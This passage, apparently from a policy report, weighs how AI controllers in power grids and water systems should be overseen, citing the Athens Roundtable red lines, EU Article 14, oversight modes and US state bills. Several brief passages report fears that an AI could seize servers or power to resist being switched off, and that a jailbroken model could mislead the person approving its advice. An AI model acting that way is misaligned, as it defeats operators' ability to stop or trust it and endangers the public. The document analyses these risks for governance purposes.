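The strict form of this view came up in London on 4 December 2025, at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that nobody should permit. They came from governments, industry, universities and civil society, and included representatives of the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies.

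The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* is the published account of the session. The Future Society is not a neutral observer, since it led the work behind the event's agenda and had co-launched a campaign for AI red lines three months earlier. It says the red lines in its account "gathered notable support" but do not represent full consensus. Participants spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed, so readers cannot tell who supported each proposal or how many did.

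One of the proposals would forbid advanced AI models from directly accessing or having executive control over critical infrastructure. AI could recommend actions but "never execute them without human intervention". The ban would also cover large financial services and the computers on which a model runs, because participants feared that an AI might acquire resources for its own purposes. An AI that controlled its own servers, or the electricity that supplies them, could be very hard to switch off. A looser proposal in the same account would "strictly limit or prohibit" autonomous control in fields such as energy and water, so the discussion did not settle whether a complete ban was necessary.

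Participants opposed letting AI act directly on these systems partly because a single error in energy or water could set off failures in other systems, some of them irreversible. They also worried about dependence on outside companies. A country that gave an outside company's model direct access to its grid or water supply might lose control over where vital resources go, either by accident or because someone intended it.

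The participants' most technical argument concerned jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safeguards. They argued that no safeguard can block every jailbreak because people can phrase a request in a nearly infinite number of ways. If a jailbroken model controlled infrastructure, its operators might not realise it was compromised.

The jailbreak argument is persuasive against language-model agents but much weaker against other learned controllers. K-water's dosing model receives only sensor readings, so an attacker cannot jailbreak it with text prompts. An intruder could falsify the readings, but that would cause errors in a conventional controller too. The proposed red line refers to "advanced AI models" but does not specify whether they include systems like K-water's. Banning language models from executing actions would not solve the whole problem either, because a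 jailbroken model could still mislead the person who has to approve its advice.

Participants in the session also expected some governments to resist a strict red line, because countries that are slow to bring AI into their infrastructure may suffer major economic and social harm. The Future Society gives no figures, and the harm would probably vary a great deal by task. A person can approve a day's pumping plan at little expense. In chemical dosing, good advice from the AI could help operators respond faster to a sudden change in the water, but a plant would still need someone available at every hour to act on it.

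Many participants feared that red lines would remain symbolic unless someone could verify compliance. In a separate discussion of military AI, they pointed out that outsiders struggle to tell whether a person has reviewed a machine's decision or approved it without checking. The same difficulty would arise in a control room. A utility could at least record how long its operators spend on each decision and how often they refuse approval, which would expose the most careless cases.

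### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, although the EU has postponed the date from which the duty applies. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, explain that high-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service.

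The duty begins at the design stage, when developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) states that these people should be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. They should also be able to disregard or override the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

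The stop procedure has to bring the system "to a halt in a safe state", according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. A grid cannot stop, so a fallback controller or a prepared operator has to take over from the AI.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action. The Act has no approval rule for power or water, but it has one for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Under *Article 14*, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

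Sharma and Pursiainen read the Act as permitting fully automated operation, provided that people can oversee it. On that reading, a utility could satisfy Article 14 with a person on the loop and still cross the red line that participants discussed at the Athens Roundtable. Where relevant, the Act also requires built-in constraints that the system cannot override, which is close to what supporters of engineered limits want.

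The Act requires developers to enable awareness of automation bias, but legal scholars argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus on developers does not adequately address the bias's causes in design and context. In a control room, for example, the developer can put a warning in the manual, but the utility decides how many other screens the night operator must watch.

### Which decisions need a person

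CISA's guidance and Article 14 both leave utilities to decide which commands a person should approve. Sharma and Pursiainen, of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, offer a way to do this. They distinguish ordinary variation, which past data can represent, from the surprises of a crisis. An AI in a situation outside its training may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People are better at reinterpreting an unfamiliar situation and weighing competing values, but stress and too much information impair their judgement. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore want to combine people and AI, and they describe four modes of oversight. The last column of the table below adds a comparable case for each.

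| Mode | The person's part | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | No routine part | Routine operation, balancing load within milliseconds, stopping a cascade of electrical failures | Protective relays, which follow fixed rules |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | Swissgrid's autopilot |
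| Human in the loop | Must approve before the system acts | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network, other decisions with severe consequences | A language model that offers a grid operator actions to accept or reject |
| Human in command | Sets the goals, limits and rules | Crises, disaster recovery, large trade-offs | Officials who decide which districts lose power first |

The choice of mode depends on how complex and risky the task is, how much harm an error would do, how quickly someone must respond and how much the operator already has to handle. One system may use several modes at once or move between them. For instance, a water utility could leave routine pumping to the AI but require an operator's approval before the AI isolates a damaged main and cuts off a neighbourhood's water.

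The first row allows AI to act without anyone's approval where people are "physically too slow to act", as long as the system's design and safeguards ensure safety. This exception is hard to avoid, because if people had to approve actions needed within milliseconds, none would happen in time. But it fits poorly with the reason for involving people in the first place. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI performs poorly in cascading failures that go beyond its training, yet stopping such a cascade is one of the tasks they would fully automate. Nobody can interrupt a command that takes effect in milliseconds, yet they also conclude from recent international standards that greater autonomy is acceptable only while people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

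Conventional automation, such as protective relays, could handle some of these tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization that discusses surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that use no AI. A utility could take that approach and reserve AI for slower decisions, where an operator has time to disagree. The fastest decisions would then depend on engineered limits, much as in the design Hobbs and colleagues describe.

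The four modes are a proposal that no experiment has tested, and they include no thresholds in seconds or megawatts. Sharma and Pursiainen apply them in detail mostly to robots, such as drones that inspect power lines and machines that crawl through pipes. For transport, including autonomous vehicles, they advise having a person approve or command high-consequence decisions in an emergency. This cannot apply to braking, when a car has a fraction of a second to act, but it could apply to later decisions, such as whether a fleet should leave a flooded district.

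For decisions that take minutes, the obstacle is the number of approvals. A dosing controller that recalculates every one to five minutes would need 12 to 60 approvals an hour, for one chemical at one plant. Nearly all the proposals would be sound, so the operator would have little reason to study each one, and evidence on how people supervise automation suggests that their attention would suffer. The time involved also helped discourage Swissgrid's operators from using the Optimizer's advice.

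Utilities could reduce the burden by having people approve a range or a plan instead of each command. An operator might approve a band of doses for the next six hours, and the software would need new approval before going outside it. Supporters of the soft form could accept this, since it resembles the intervention points that CISA and its partners recommend. Whether the Athens proposal would allow it depends on what counts as human intervention. If approving the band is enough, much of what K-water does today might be allowed with a few changes. If each dose needs its own approval, an operator would have to give it every few minutes, day and night.

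## The view that shared dependence is the danger and infrastructure must run without AI

Engineered limits and human approval both apply to one controller at a time. Some accident researchers, infrastructure-security specialists and utility engineers worry more about the connections between systems. A grid could fail even if every controller on it stayed within its limits, because the grid relies on telecoms, telecoms rely on electricity, and both rely on software running elsewhere. People who hold this view mostly accept AI in control rooms but want every essential service to be able to run without it.

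### Accidents that no single part causes

The theory behind this view comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In 1979, much of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the plant came close to a disastrous release of radioactivity. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow concluded that the people running such plants could not prevent catastrophes just by trying harder. He called these accidents normal because the system's design makes them inevitable, not because they are common.

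Normal accidents happen in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that components can affect each other "outside the normal production sequence", a phrase *when accidents are normal* quotes from Perrow. At a water plant, for example, operators expect the dosing pump to affect the water in the settling tank, but they may not expect a leak from the pump to short-circuit a sensor cable beside it. Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so one failure causes the next before anybody can step in.

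A power grid has both properties. All its generators share one frequency, so a disturbance at one end reaches the other within seconds, and when a line fails, its current shifts onto other lines. Water networks are more loosely coupled because their tanks hold hours of supply. Telecoms networks reroute traffic almost instantly, which can overload the remaining links, but many phone masts have batteries that last a few hours.

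These three systems also need one another. If a storm cuts the power to a district, the water pumps stop, the tanks begin to empty and the phone masts switch to batteries. If the batteries run out before the power returns, the grid operator loses contact with substations and repair crews. This delays repairs, and tanks that would otherwise have lasted until the power returned run dry. Each company may have planned well for its own failures, but the water company's plan depended on the batteries in another company's phone masts.

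Sharma and Pursiainen apply the theory to AI. They identify electricity and telecoms as hubs through which failures often spread, so an error that starts in an AI system can do its worst damage far from that system.

AI can also tighten the coupling by using up slack. A program that minimises cost will tend to hold less water in reservoirs and keep fewer generators on standby, because spare supply costs money. Engineers can require the program to keep a reserve, but they then have to decide how much an unfamiliar emergency would need.

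Perrow also argued that extra warnings and safeguards can backfire by making a system more complex. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. By the same reasoning, a safety filter and a fallback controller are two more programs that can interact with the AI in ways nobody expected.

Some researchers are less pessimistic. Studies of "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, suggest that careful training and prompt reporting of small errors can keep complex, tightly coupled systems safe for long periods. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because even decades without an accident would not contradict it.

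### AI needs the services it helps to run

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing energy, transport and communications, they say, while the data centres that run it need electricity, water and telecoms.

A grid operator could get caught in this loop if its AI dispatch software ran in a distant data centre. The data centre might use electricity from the same grid and cooling water from the city, and receive measurements through a fibre-optic cable. In a blackout, its own generators would probably keep the computers on, but equipment along the cable could lose power and the city's pumps could stop delivering cooling water. The operator would then lose the AI just when the grid most needed rebalancing.

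The loop matters most when operators restart the grid after a total blackout. They begin with a few power plants that can start without outside electricity, then reconnect lines and customers piece by piece. Any software they rely on for this has to run before grid power is restored.

Running the AI locally avoids much of the problem. A small dosing model can run on a computer at the water plant, backed up by the plant's own generator, whereas a large language model usually needs a data centre. Bochman suggests in *AI Guardrails #2* that US agencies may start to discourage cloud AI near operational technology, which would push utilities towards models they run themselves.

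Several US groups want the government to treat these dependencies as a single problem. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for an authority to coordinate water, power and data infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that AI already serves as underlying infrastructure but has no official status as infrastructure, so it lacks shared protection standards and a map of its assets. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group wants CISA to lead the sector's cybersecurity, although other departments already have large roles in AI policy.

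AI may also help find hidden dependencies. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that the US Energy Department uses AI to model how critical systems rely on one another.

### The Carnegie paper's warning about timing

The Carnegie paper's main claim is that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. Pendleton and colleagues, who spent a year on the research, had warned in a January 2024 paper about the concentration of essential systems in a handful of cloud companies, and they say several large cloud outages have since confirmed that warning. They see a similar concentration in AI, where a few companies receive most of the investment and few guardrails have emerged.

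Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since, and they expect AI to cause similar problems with more serious consequences. A failed AI model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course.

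The comparison with the internet helps show how hard it is to remove a technology once utilities have built their work around it. It is less helpful for judging whether utilities should have waited, because going online also brought them large benefits and they added many of their protections later. Someone who favours rapid deployment could cite the same history.

The paper's claim that AI is becoming essential to the grid also goes further than the best-documented American uses support. ERCOT's machine-learning tools, for instance, do not operate any equipment. The warning is therefore partly a prediction. If it is right, though, waiting for proof would use up time that, according to the paper, is short.

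Pendleton and colleagues draw their remedies from established practice in bringing new technology into critical systems. The remedies are addressed to every branch of US federal and state government, and to businesses and non-governmental bodies. They want action now because changing course will become "difficult and prohibitively costly" once AI is embedded in infrastructure. They also think the current investment boom can cover the cost of making AI more resilient. In a separate column, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI relies on, so that the failure of one component doesn't cause a wider outage.

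### When many utilities use the same AI

*Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) describes the danger that a single failure in cyberspace could spread widely, with catastrophic consequences. A shared AI model or cloud provider creates this kind of risk for utilities that have no physical connection to one another.

Sharing an AI provider can make simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose 20 utilities each have a 1 per cent chance of an AI failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more utilities fail on the same day is about one in 730,000. If all 20 use one provider and fail only when it does, the chance is one in 100, and all 20 fail together. In both cases the group averages one utility failure every five days, and a utility that looked only at its own record would see no difference.

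Simultaneous failures are worse than isolated ones because utilities plan on getting help from each other. A water company can borrow crews and equipment from a neighbour, but not if the neighbour has the same emergency. Grid operators face a similar problem because the N-1 rule covers the loss of only one component. If the same faulty update reached the controllers of ten power plants, the grid could lose all ten at once.

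An outage at the provider is easy to notice, and a fallback controller can start when the commands stop. A shared error that produces plausible commands is harder to catch. Bochman, in *AI Guardrails #3*, calls reliance on outside AI for critical decisions "an unacceptable single point of failure" and warns that an AI might weaken the system by giving slightly worse recommendations for months. Operators who discovered the problem might then have no recent period of normal operation to return to.

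Sharing a provider has advantages too. A provider that finds a flaw at one plant can correct it at all of them, and a small town probably can't afford to build and test its own model. Utilities could keep some of these benefits by installing updates at a few plants first and having a fallback that doesn't rely on the same provider.

### Blocking the worst outcome with a physical device

Researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory spent years finding and closing weaknesses in energy infrastructure before concluding that nobody could patch them all. They then developed consequence-driven engineering, which starts from the worst possible damage and works backwards. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes four steps, in which engineers choose the operations that must not fail, map everything those operations depend on, work out how an attacker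 could cause the most harm, and remove or interrupt the digital path to that harm.

The laboratory first tried the method with the utility Florida Power and Light. It reports more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and defence sites. In one case, its researchers examined how an attacker could disrupt a gas company enough to affect gas-fired power plants. Across thousands of miles of pipeline, they identified a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection.

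The method assumes a skilled attacker, but it also applies to AI mistakes, because a harmful command damages a pump in the same way whoever sends it. Bochman helped develop the laboratory's broader approach and now works for the water consultancy West Yost. Before an AI influences any critical function, he wants engineers to identify the physical or mechanical safeguard that would prevent a catastrophe if the AI were wrong.

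Lampe and Wright (2024), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides*, examine a pumping station with cloud-based control. They assume that an attacker has defeated all the digital security and ask what the worst result would be. The attacker could wreck the pumps by switching them on and off quickly, causing an 18-month outage. Lampe and Wright want a safeguard that relies on physical laws, has no network connection and is visible to staff. Wright (2024), in *CIE Basic Presentation*, chooses a mechanical time-delay relay. A relay of this kind in the pump's control circuit can enforce a wait between starts, whatever command arrives from the cloud.

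Lampe and Wright also simplify the pump. Their imaginary designers considered a networked drive that could vary the pump's speed, but chose a plain on/off relay because the pump didn't need several speeds. This leaves an attacker or a faulty controller less to manipulate. At a station where varying the speed would save electricity, the same choice would give up some of the benefit of AI.

A physical device prevents only the outcome engineers chose it to prevent. The relay stops rapid switching, but it doesn't stop an AI from leaving the pump off while a tank drains. Bochman suggests a fixed maximum feed rate for treatment chemicals, which would prevent an overdose but not an underdose. Lampe and Wright also note that if a utility controls its chlorine equipment remotely, staff who no longer visit might not notice that the tank is empty when the screen shows it as full.

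Grids are harder to protect this way. Protective relays can disconnect equipment before it burns out, but each disconnection puts more load on the rest of the grid.

### Running without AI

Physical limits can protect the pumps, but a utility still has to keep the water flowing. Through its CI Fortify initiative, which began in May 2026, CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telecoms, internet, vendors and service providers "will be unreliable", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The American Hospital Association (2026) lists the preparations, which include disconnecting from outside networks, backing up critical files and practising manual operation. CISA wrote this advice with foreign attackers in mind, but a cloud AI is also an outside service, so a utility that followed the advice would have to be able to work without the AI.

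Some water utilities can already run without AI. In November 2023, attackers based in Iran shut down the control system of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. *Securing water systems against cyber-threats* (Menser, 2025) reports that staff switched to manual operation and kept supplying the city and three neighbouring townships. Menser calls this ability "only a temporary advantage", because it depends on old analogue equipment that utilities will eventually replace.

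Bochman would preserve the ability to operate manually through progressively longer drills: a day without SCADA, a week without power and a month without AI. The month without AI would be demanding, since the utility in Lampe and Wright's example has a contract to staff manual operation for up to two weeks and would need emergency workers after that.

Electricity companies cannot copy the water utilities directly. Bochman says the electricity companies lost the ability to operate manually long ago, and nobody could balance a grid's frequency by hand from second to second. Running a grid without AI therefore means keeping conventional automation that works without the AI's models, computers or data links.

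### The cost of staying independent

Spare equipment and trained staff cost money every day, even if the disaster they guard against never comes. Wright and Lampe (2024), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook*, describe a fictional small utility that wants remote control partly because its workers spend one to two hours driving to distant stations. The utility has little money for spare parts and would have to install any new safeguard at every station. Bochman expects many real utilities to lose 30 to 40 per cent of their workers to retirement within a few years. Vendors promise to cut pumping energy costs by 20 to 30 per cent, so a manager who refuses AI may look irresponsible to customers.

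Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents a disaster. Bochman gives the example of an AI error that causes a $50 million water main break. If spare equipment and manual training cost a utility $500,000 a year, they would pay for themselves by preventing one such break every 100 years. Nobody has enough experience of AI control to estimate how often such errors would happen. A utility may also spend too little because its customers bear much of the harm.

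Supporters reply that infrastructure companies already pay for protection they rarely use. A grid operator buys reserves every day in case its largest plant fails, and few people consider that money wasted when the plant keeps running. Consequence-driven engineering also limits the cost by concentrating on the worst outcomes, and a time-delay relay costs much less than replacing a destroyed pump.

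Governments can pay part of the cost. Idaho now gives water projects a better chance of a state grant if they include the laboratory's engineering principles, and 45 per cent of the communities that responded to the state's call for interest said they would include them. Andrew Ohrt of West Yost told Menser that 80 per cent of the necessary changes are relatively straightforward. West Yost has a commercial interest in that claim because it was the first company to license the laboratory's method.

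Keeping enough people to run a plant by hand is the more expensive part. If a utility bought AI to reduce its staff, this requirement would cancel much of the saving. K-water's experience suggests that a utility can keep these workers and still save money with AI, because the savings K-water reports do not include wages and its Hwaseong plant still has staff on every shift.

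## The view that deployment should come first and rules should follow problems

Some US legislators, free-market policy groups and industry bodies think governments should not make utilities pay for spare equipment, manual drills and human approval before their AI has caused any harm. They want governments to let utilities adopt AI under their existing duties, ask them for a general plan to manage the risks, and write specific rules once experience shows where they are needed.

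Thierer (2026), in *Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*, advises Ohio's legislators to find out which laws already cover algorithms and then look for gaps. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says technology policy needs "patience and humility". Jake Morabito of ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for state legislators, similarly wants governments to deal with "clear, proven concerns" and face a high bar for any further regulation.

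### Duties that already apply

Electricity companies are already accountable for reliability. According to *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Energy Department in April 2024, more than 1,800 organisations must keep evidence that they comply with over 100 reliability standards. The standards apply whether a person, a fixed program or a learned controller gave the command.

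Existing rules can also be stricter than new ones. In 2026 California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1011, that would have given electricity and gas utilities 24 hours to report certain failures linked to automated systems. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications pointed out in its analysis of the bill, *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), that the state's utility regulator already requires reports of serious incidents within two hours, or within four hours outside working hours.

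General duties do less to help a regulator prevent the first accident. In a later analysis of the same bill, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) found that the regulator had no specific safety requirements for AI that operates electrical and gas equipment, and that it was unclear whether the regulator knew which AI models every utility used. Such a regulator may learn about a badly trained AI controller only when customers lose power.

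### A draft rule that covered the wrong equipment

SB 1011 is also good evidence that detailed rules fit the technology badly when legislators write them early. As introduced, the bill required a person to approve every output of a "high-risk automated decision system" and barred these systems from acting independently. Utilities would also have had to test each system for 18 months while people audited its output.

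The committee's staff found that these rules would have covered devices that have protected the public for years. These include automatic reclosers, which cut the power when they sense a fault on a line and restore it if the fault clears, and valves that shut off gas pipelines in an earthquake. Neither device can wait for approval, and a delayed recloser could start a wildfire. California's association of municipal utilities called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated systems.

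Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, argued that AI can make dangerous mistakes and that California should not rely on unmonitored algorithms to keep its grid safe. Within about five weeks of the committee's hearing, legislators had replaced the detailed rules with a requirement that the regulator write AI standards by 2028. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected that the definition of AI could cover decades-old control systems. On 28 May the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

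The drafting mistake concerned conventional automation, which engineers understand well. Legislators learned what a recloser does from the utilities' objections, and more years of experience with AI would not have taught them this. The episode therefore supports consulting engineers before writing a rule more than it supports waiting for an accident.

### What delay costs and what use reveals

NERC's comments list many ways AI might make the grid more reliable, including controlling voltage, restoring power after an outage, and adjusting protection settings automatically. NERC also expects AI to let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, which matters because skilled workers are scarce. If these benefits are real, a rule that delays them will allow some outages that AI would have prevented.

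The list is weak evidence of how many there are. NERC called its view preliminary and gave no figures. According to a footnote, it drew on an online slideshow and other public information, some of it AI-generated.

The evidence from California on wildfires is somewhat better. State Senate analysts report that utilities' AI tools have had early success in reducing fires started by utility equipment and in alerting emergency crews when a fire breaks out. People could die if such tools are delayed. But these tools give warnings, by finding risky equipment and spotting fires on camera, and even people who oppose direct control accept AI that does this.

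K-water's reported savings give a rough idea of the cost of delaying direct AI control. A company in its position would give up about $6.8 million for each year it waited. The hypothetical $50 million water main break that Bochman describes would cancel more than seven years of those savings. Delay therefore loses money only if AI errors that serious happen less than about once every seven years, and nobody has enough experience to know how often they happen.

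Supporters reply that utilities can get this experience only by using AI. According to Utility Dive, a director at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, said that executives who doubted AI five years earlier were now using it in innovative projects. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four lessons that PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, drew from its own trials, and five needs it must meet to use AI successfully over the long term. Swissgrid did not discover that operators ignored its Optimizer's advice until it gave them the tool. Luo and colleagues likewise learned from their trials how hard it is to list every limit beforehand.

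Thierer also points to the internet, which the US regulated lightly and Europe regulated heavily. Of the world's 25 largest digital companies, 18 are now American and two are European. Many other differences between the two economies could explain this gap. The comparison also concerns businesses whose customers can usually go elsewhere if a service fails, while a water company's customers cannot. The Carnegie paper draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same period, since utilities that went online then are still struggling with the resulting security problems.

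### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is the clearest legal expression of this view. It allows state and local government to restrict the private use of computers and software, including AI, only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) compares this to strict scrutiny, the hardest test US courts apply to a law.

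The Act also imposes a duty on anyone who puts AI in control of critical infrastructure, a term that covers 22 types of facility, including power plants and water systems. That duty changed a great deal between January and April 2025. The bill first introduced in the Montana Legislature would have come close to requiring that intervention work under stress.

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
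|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a critical facility, in whole or in part | Only a "critical artificial intelligence system" |
| Switching the AI off | Deployer must be able to disable its control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Running without the AI | Deployer must have a fallback and a plan to continue operations | No requirement |
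| Risk management policy | Deployer must put it in place, review it every year and test it | Deployer must write a reasonable policy "after deploying the system" |

The sponsor, Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov, requested the change himself. A Senate committee held a hearing on 30 January and approved the amended bill on 25 February, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 212*. Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025) shows that the bill passed the Senate on 1 March and the House on 28 March, and that the governor signed it on 16 April.

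The amendment text published by the Montana Legislature gives no reason for removing the shutdown duty. On AI regulation in general, MultiState quotes Senator Zolnikov as saying that most states are going in the wrong direction "because of fear-mongering" and that the result is unfair to business.

The remaining requirement to write a policy is light. A deployer has to consider a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but does not have to follow it. A plan written under federal requirements is enough. The Act sets no deadline, names no agency to check the policy and provides no penalty for failing to write one. It also refers to an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI, apparently meaning ISO/IEC 42001.

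Even this duty may not cover many controllers. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines critical artificial intelligence as a system built and deployed to make a "consequential decision", or that plays a substantial part in making one, but it doesn't define "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI law used the phrase for decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan. Choosing a town's chlorine dose is plainly consequential in the ordinary sense, but a utility could argue that Montana's term has Colorado's narrower meaning.

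The definition also excludes AI that performs "a narrow procedural task" or does preparatory work for someone else's decision. A utility might claim the first exception for a dosing model that produces a single number. Another exception covers software that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, if its terms of use prohibit unlawful content. This would probably exempt language models that advise control-room operators, but not an agent that operates equipment.

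A less visible amendment removed the ability to shut down an infrastructure AI from the original bill's list of compelling interests that justify regulation. The Act lists only the writing of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a state agency could still argue for a shutdown rule, but it might have to prove to a court that the rule serves a compelling interest.

Another late change favoured the government. After the committee's amendment, the Montana bill allowed restrictions only for public health or safety, whereas the Act accepts any interest "of the highest order in protecting the public".

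Supporters of the Act sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. Palmetto Promise's *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* lists human override mechanisms among the law's key provisions, although legislators had removed them. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, also say that Montana combined its new right with safeguards for infrastructure. They think legislators can require "human override mechanisms" without weakening the right. By their reasoning, Montana could have kept the shutdown duty and still passed a right to compute.

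### Which states copied the clause

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* keeps the duty and tightens it. A deployer must have a risk management policy before it switches the AI on or within a reasonable period after, and the policy must conform to a recognised framework. The bill repeats the reference to a "4200" standard, which suggests that its drafters worked from Montana's text. Its exemption is narrower, covering only AI that can do no more than preparatory work, carrying out decisions a person has already made, or cybersecurity, so a controller that chooses a dose and sends it to a pump would not be exempt.

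The Ohio House's *House Bill 392* does not require an off switch either, but it counts the "continued and reliable operation" of critical infrastructure as a compelling interest, so a regulator could defend a shutdown rule more easily than in Montana. A committee had approved the bill by August 2026, but the full House had not. A bill from the South Carolina General Assembly, the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), would also require risk management policies. It has been in a House committee since January 2026.

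Other versions drop the duty altogether. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model for other states, mentions risk management policies for infrastructure only as something a government may have a compelling interest in requiring. The New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) does the same. The state's House approved the bill in March 2026, but it did not become law. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent for further study.

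California went in the opposite direction with SB 833, another McNerney bill. It began as a declaration of the legislature's intent to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) records that the Senate passed a version by 37 votes to 0.

The latest text of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 833*, would require a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve each action in advance. If the staff who oversee the AI decide that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency can review the AI's actions periodically instead. That exception could easily cover a controller that acts every few minutes. The bill applies only to state agencies, not to private electricity companies or city water departments. An Assembly committee held it back on 13 August 2026.

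### Failures too large to learn from

Critics object that a society can learn from accidents only if it can recover from them. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade association, praised New Hampshire's bill for letting the state step in "where there is real harm". But the first real harm from a grid controller could be a blackout across several states, whereas a faulty shopping app might only get a few orders wrong.

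US grid reliability standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make such standards mandatory, and enforcement began in 2007. Supporters of deploying first now cite these rules as sufficient. The rules did follow a problem, as supporters recommend, but that problem seriously harmed customers.

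Rare failures also take a long time to detect. A controller that causes a disaster once every 100 years of operation on average has about a 5 per cent chance of running for 300 years without one (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Engineers would therefore need roughly 300 years of operation without a disaster to be confident that the true rate was lower. A company with 43 water plants could collect that much experience in seven years, if the plants' failures were independent and the software stayed the same, but a country with one transmission grid would need the full 300 years.

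Supporters can answer that utilities don't have to wait for disasters, because small errors are more common and reveal many of the same weaknesses. A utility could learn each time a safety filter blocks a command or an operator takes over from the AI. It could also start where mistakes do little harm, as Swissgrid did when it gave its autopilot only the slower reserves and kept faster ones as backup. This is a good reply for water treatment and narrow grid tasks, but it is weaker for failures that appear only in extreme conditions or when many systems fail together, since ordinary operation may give no warning of them.

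The reply also depends on utilities recording small errors and telling each other about them. Montana's Act requires neither. California's existing two-hour rule covers deaths, major damage and similar events, so it would exclude most near misses. An earlier version of SB 833 would have required organisations to report any AI failure in critical infrastructure that staff had to correct by hand to prevent harm, within four hours if the danger was urgent and continuing. Legislators removed that requirement in July 2025.

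## Whether the failures can be foreseen

A utility can correct its AI after a small mistake, but it needs to foresee catastrophic ones. The first of the four tests is whether it can. Engineers know the main types of failure well, but they find it much harder to estimate how often each will happen. A record without failures helps less with that estimate than it seems to.

### How AI controllers fail

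Many failures start with distribution shift, when a learned controller meets conditions its training data didn't cover. Its commands are usually sound in conditions that fall between its training examples. Outside that range they can be badly wrong, yet they look as definite as any others. Grids are acquiring equipment that older data doesn't cover. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand dropped off a grid after a fault because protective devices reacted to the voltage, according to *The Race between Protection and Control* (Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026). A controller trained on records from before the data centres arrived would have no example of this, and might order more generation just as demand fell.

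Drift is a slower kind of failure, in which a controller that was accurate at first gets a little worse each month as pumps wear out, sensors age and households install solar panels. In a water network, growing leaks and a new housing estate change how much pressure each pump setting produces. No single day looks unusual, so an alarm designed for sudden changes won't go off. Engineers can foresee drift more easily than most failures, because they can compare the controller's predictions with measurements every week. But the usual remedy is retraining, which produces a different controller with failures of its own.

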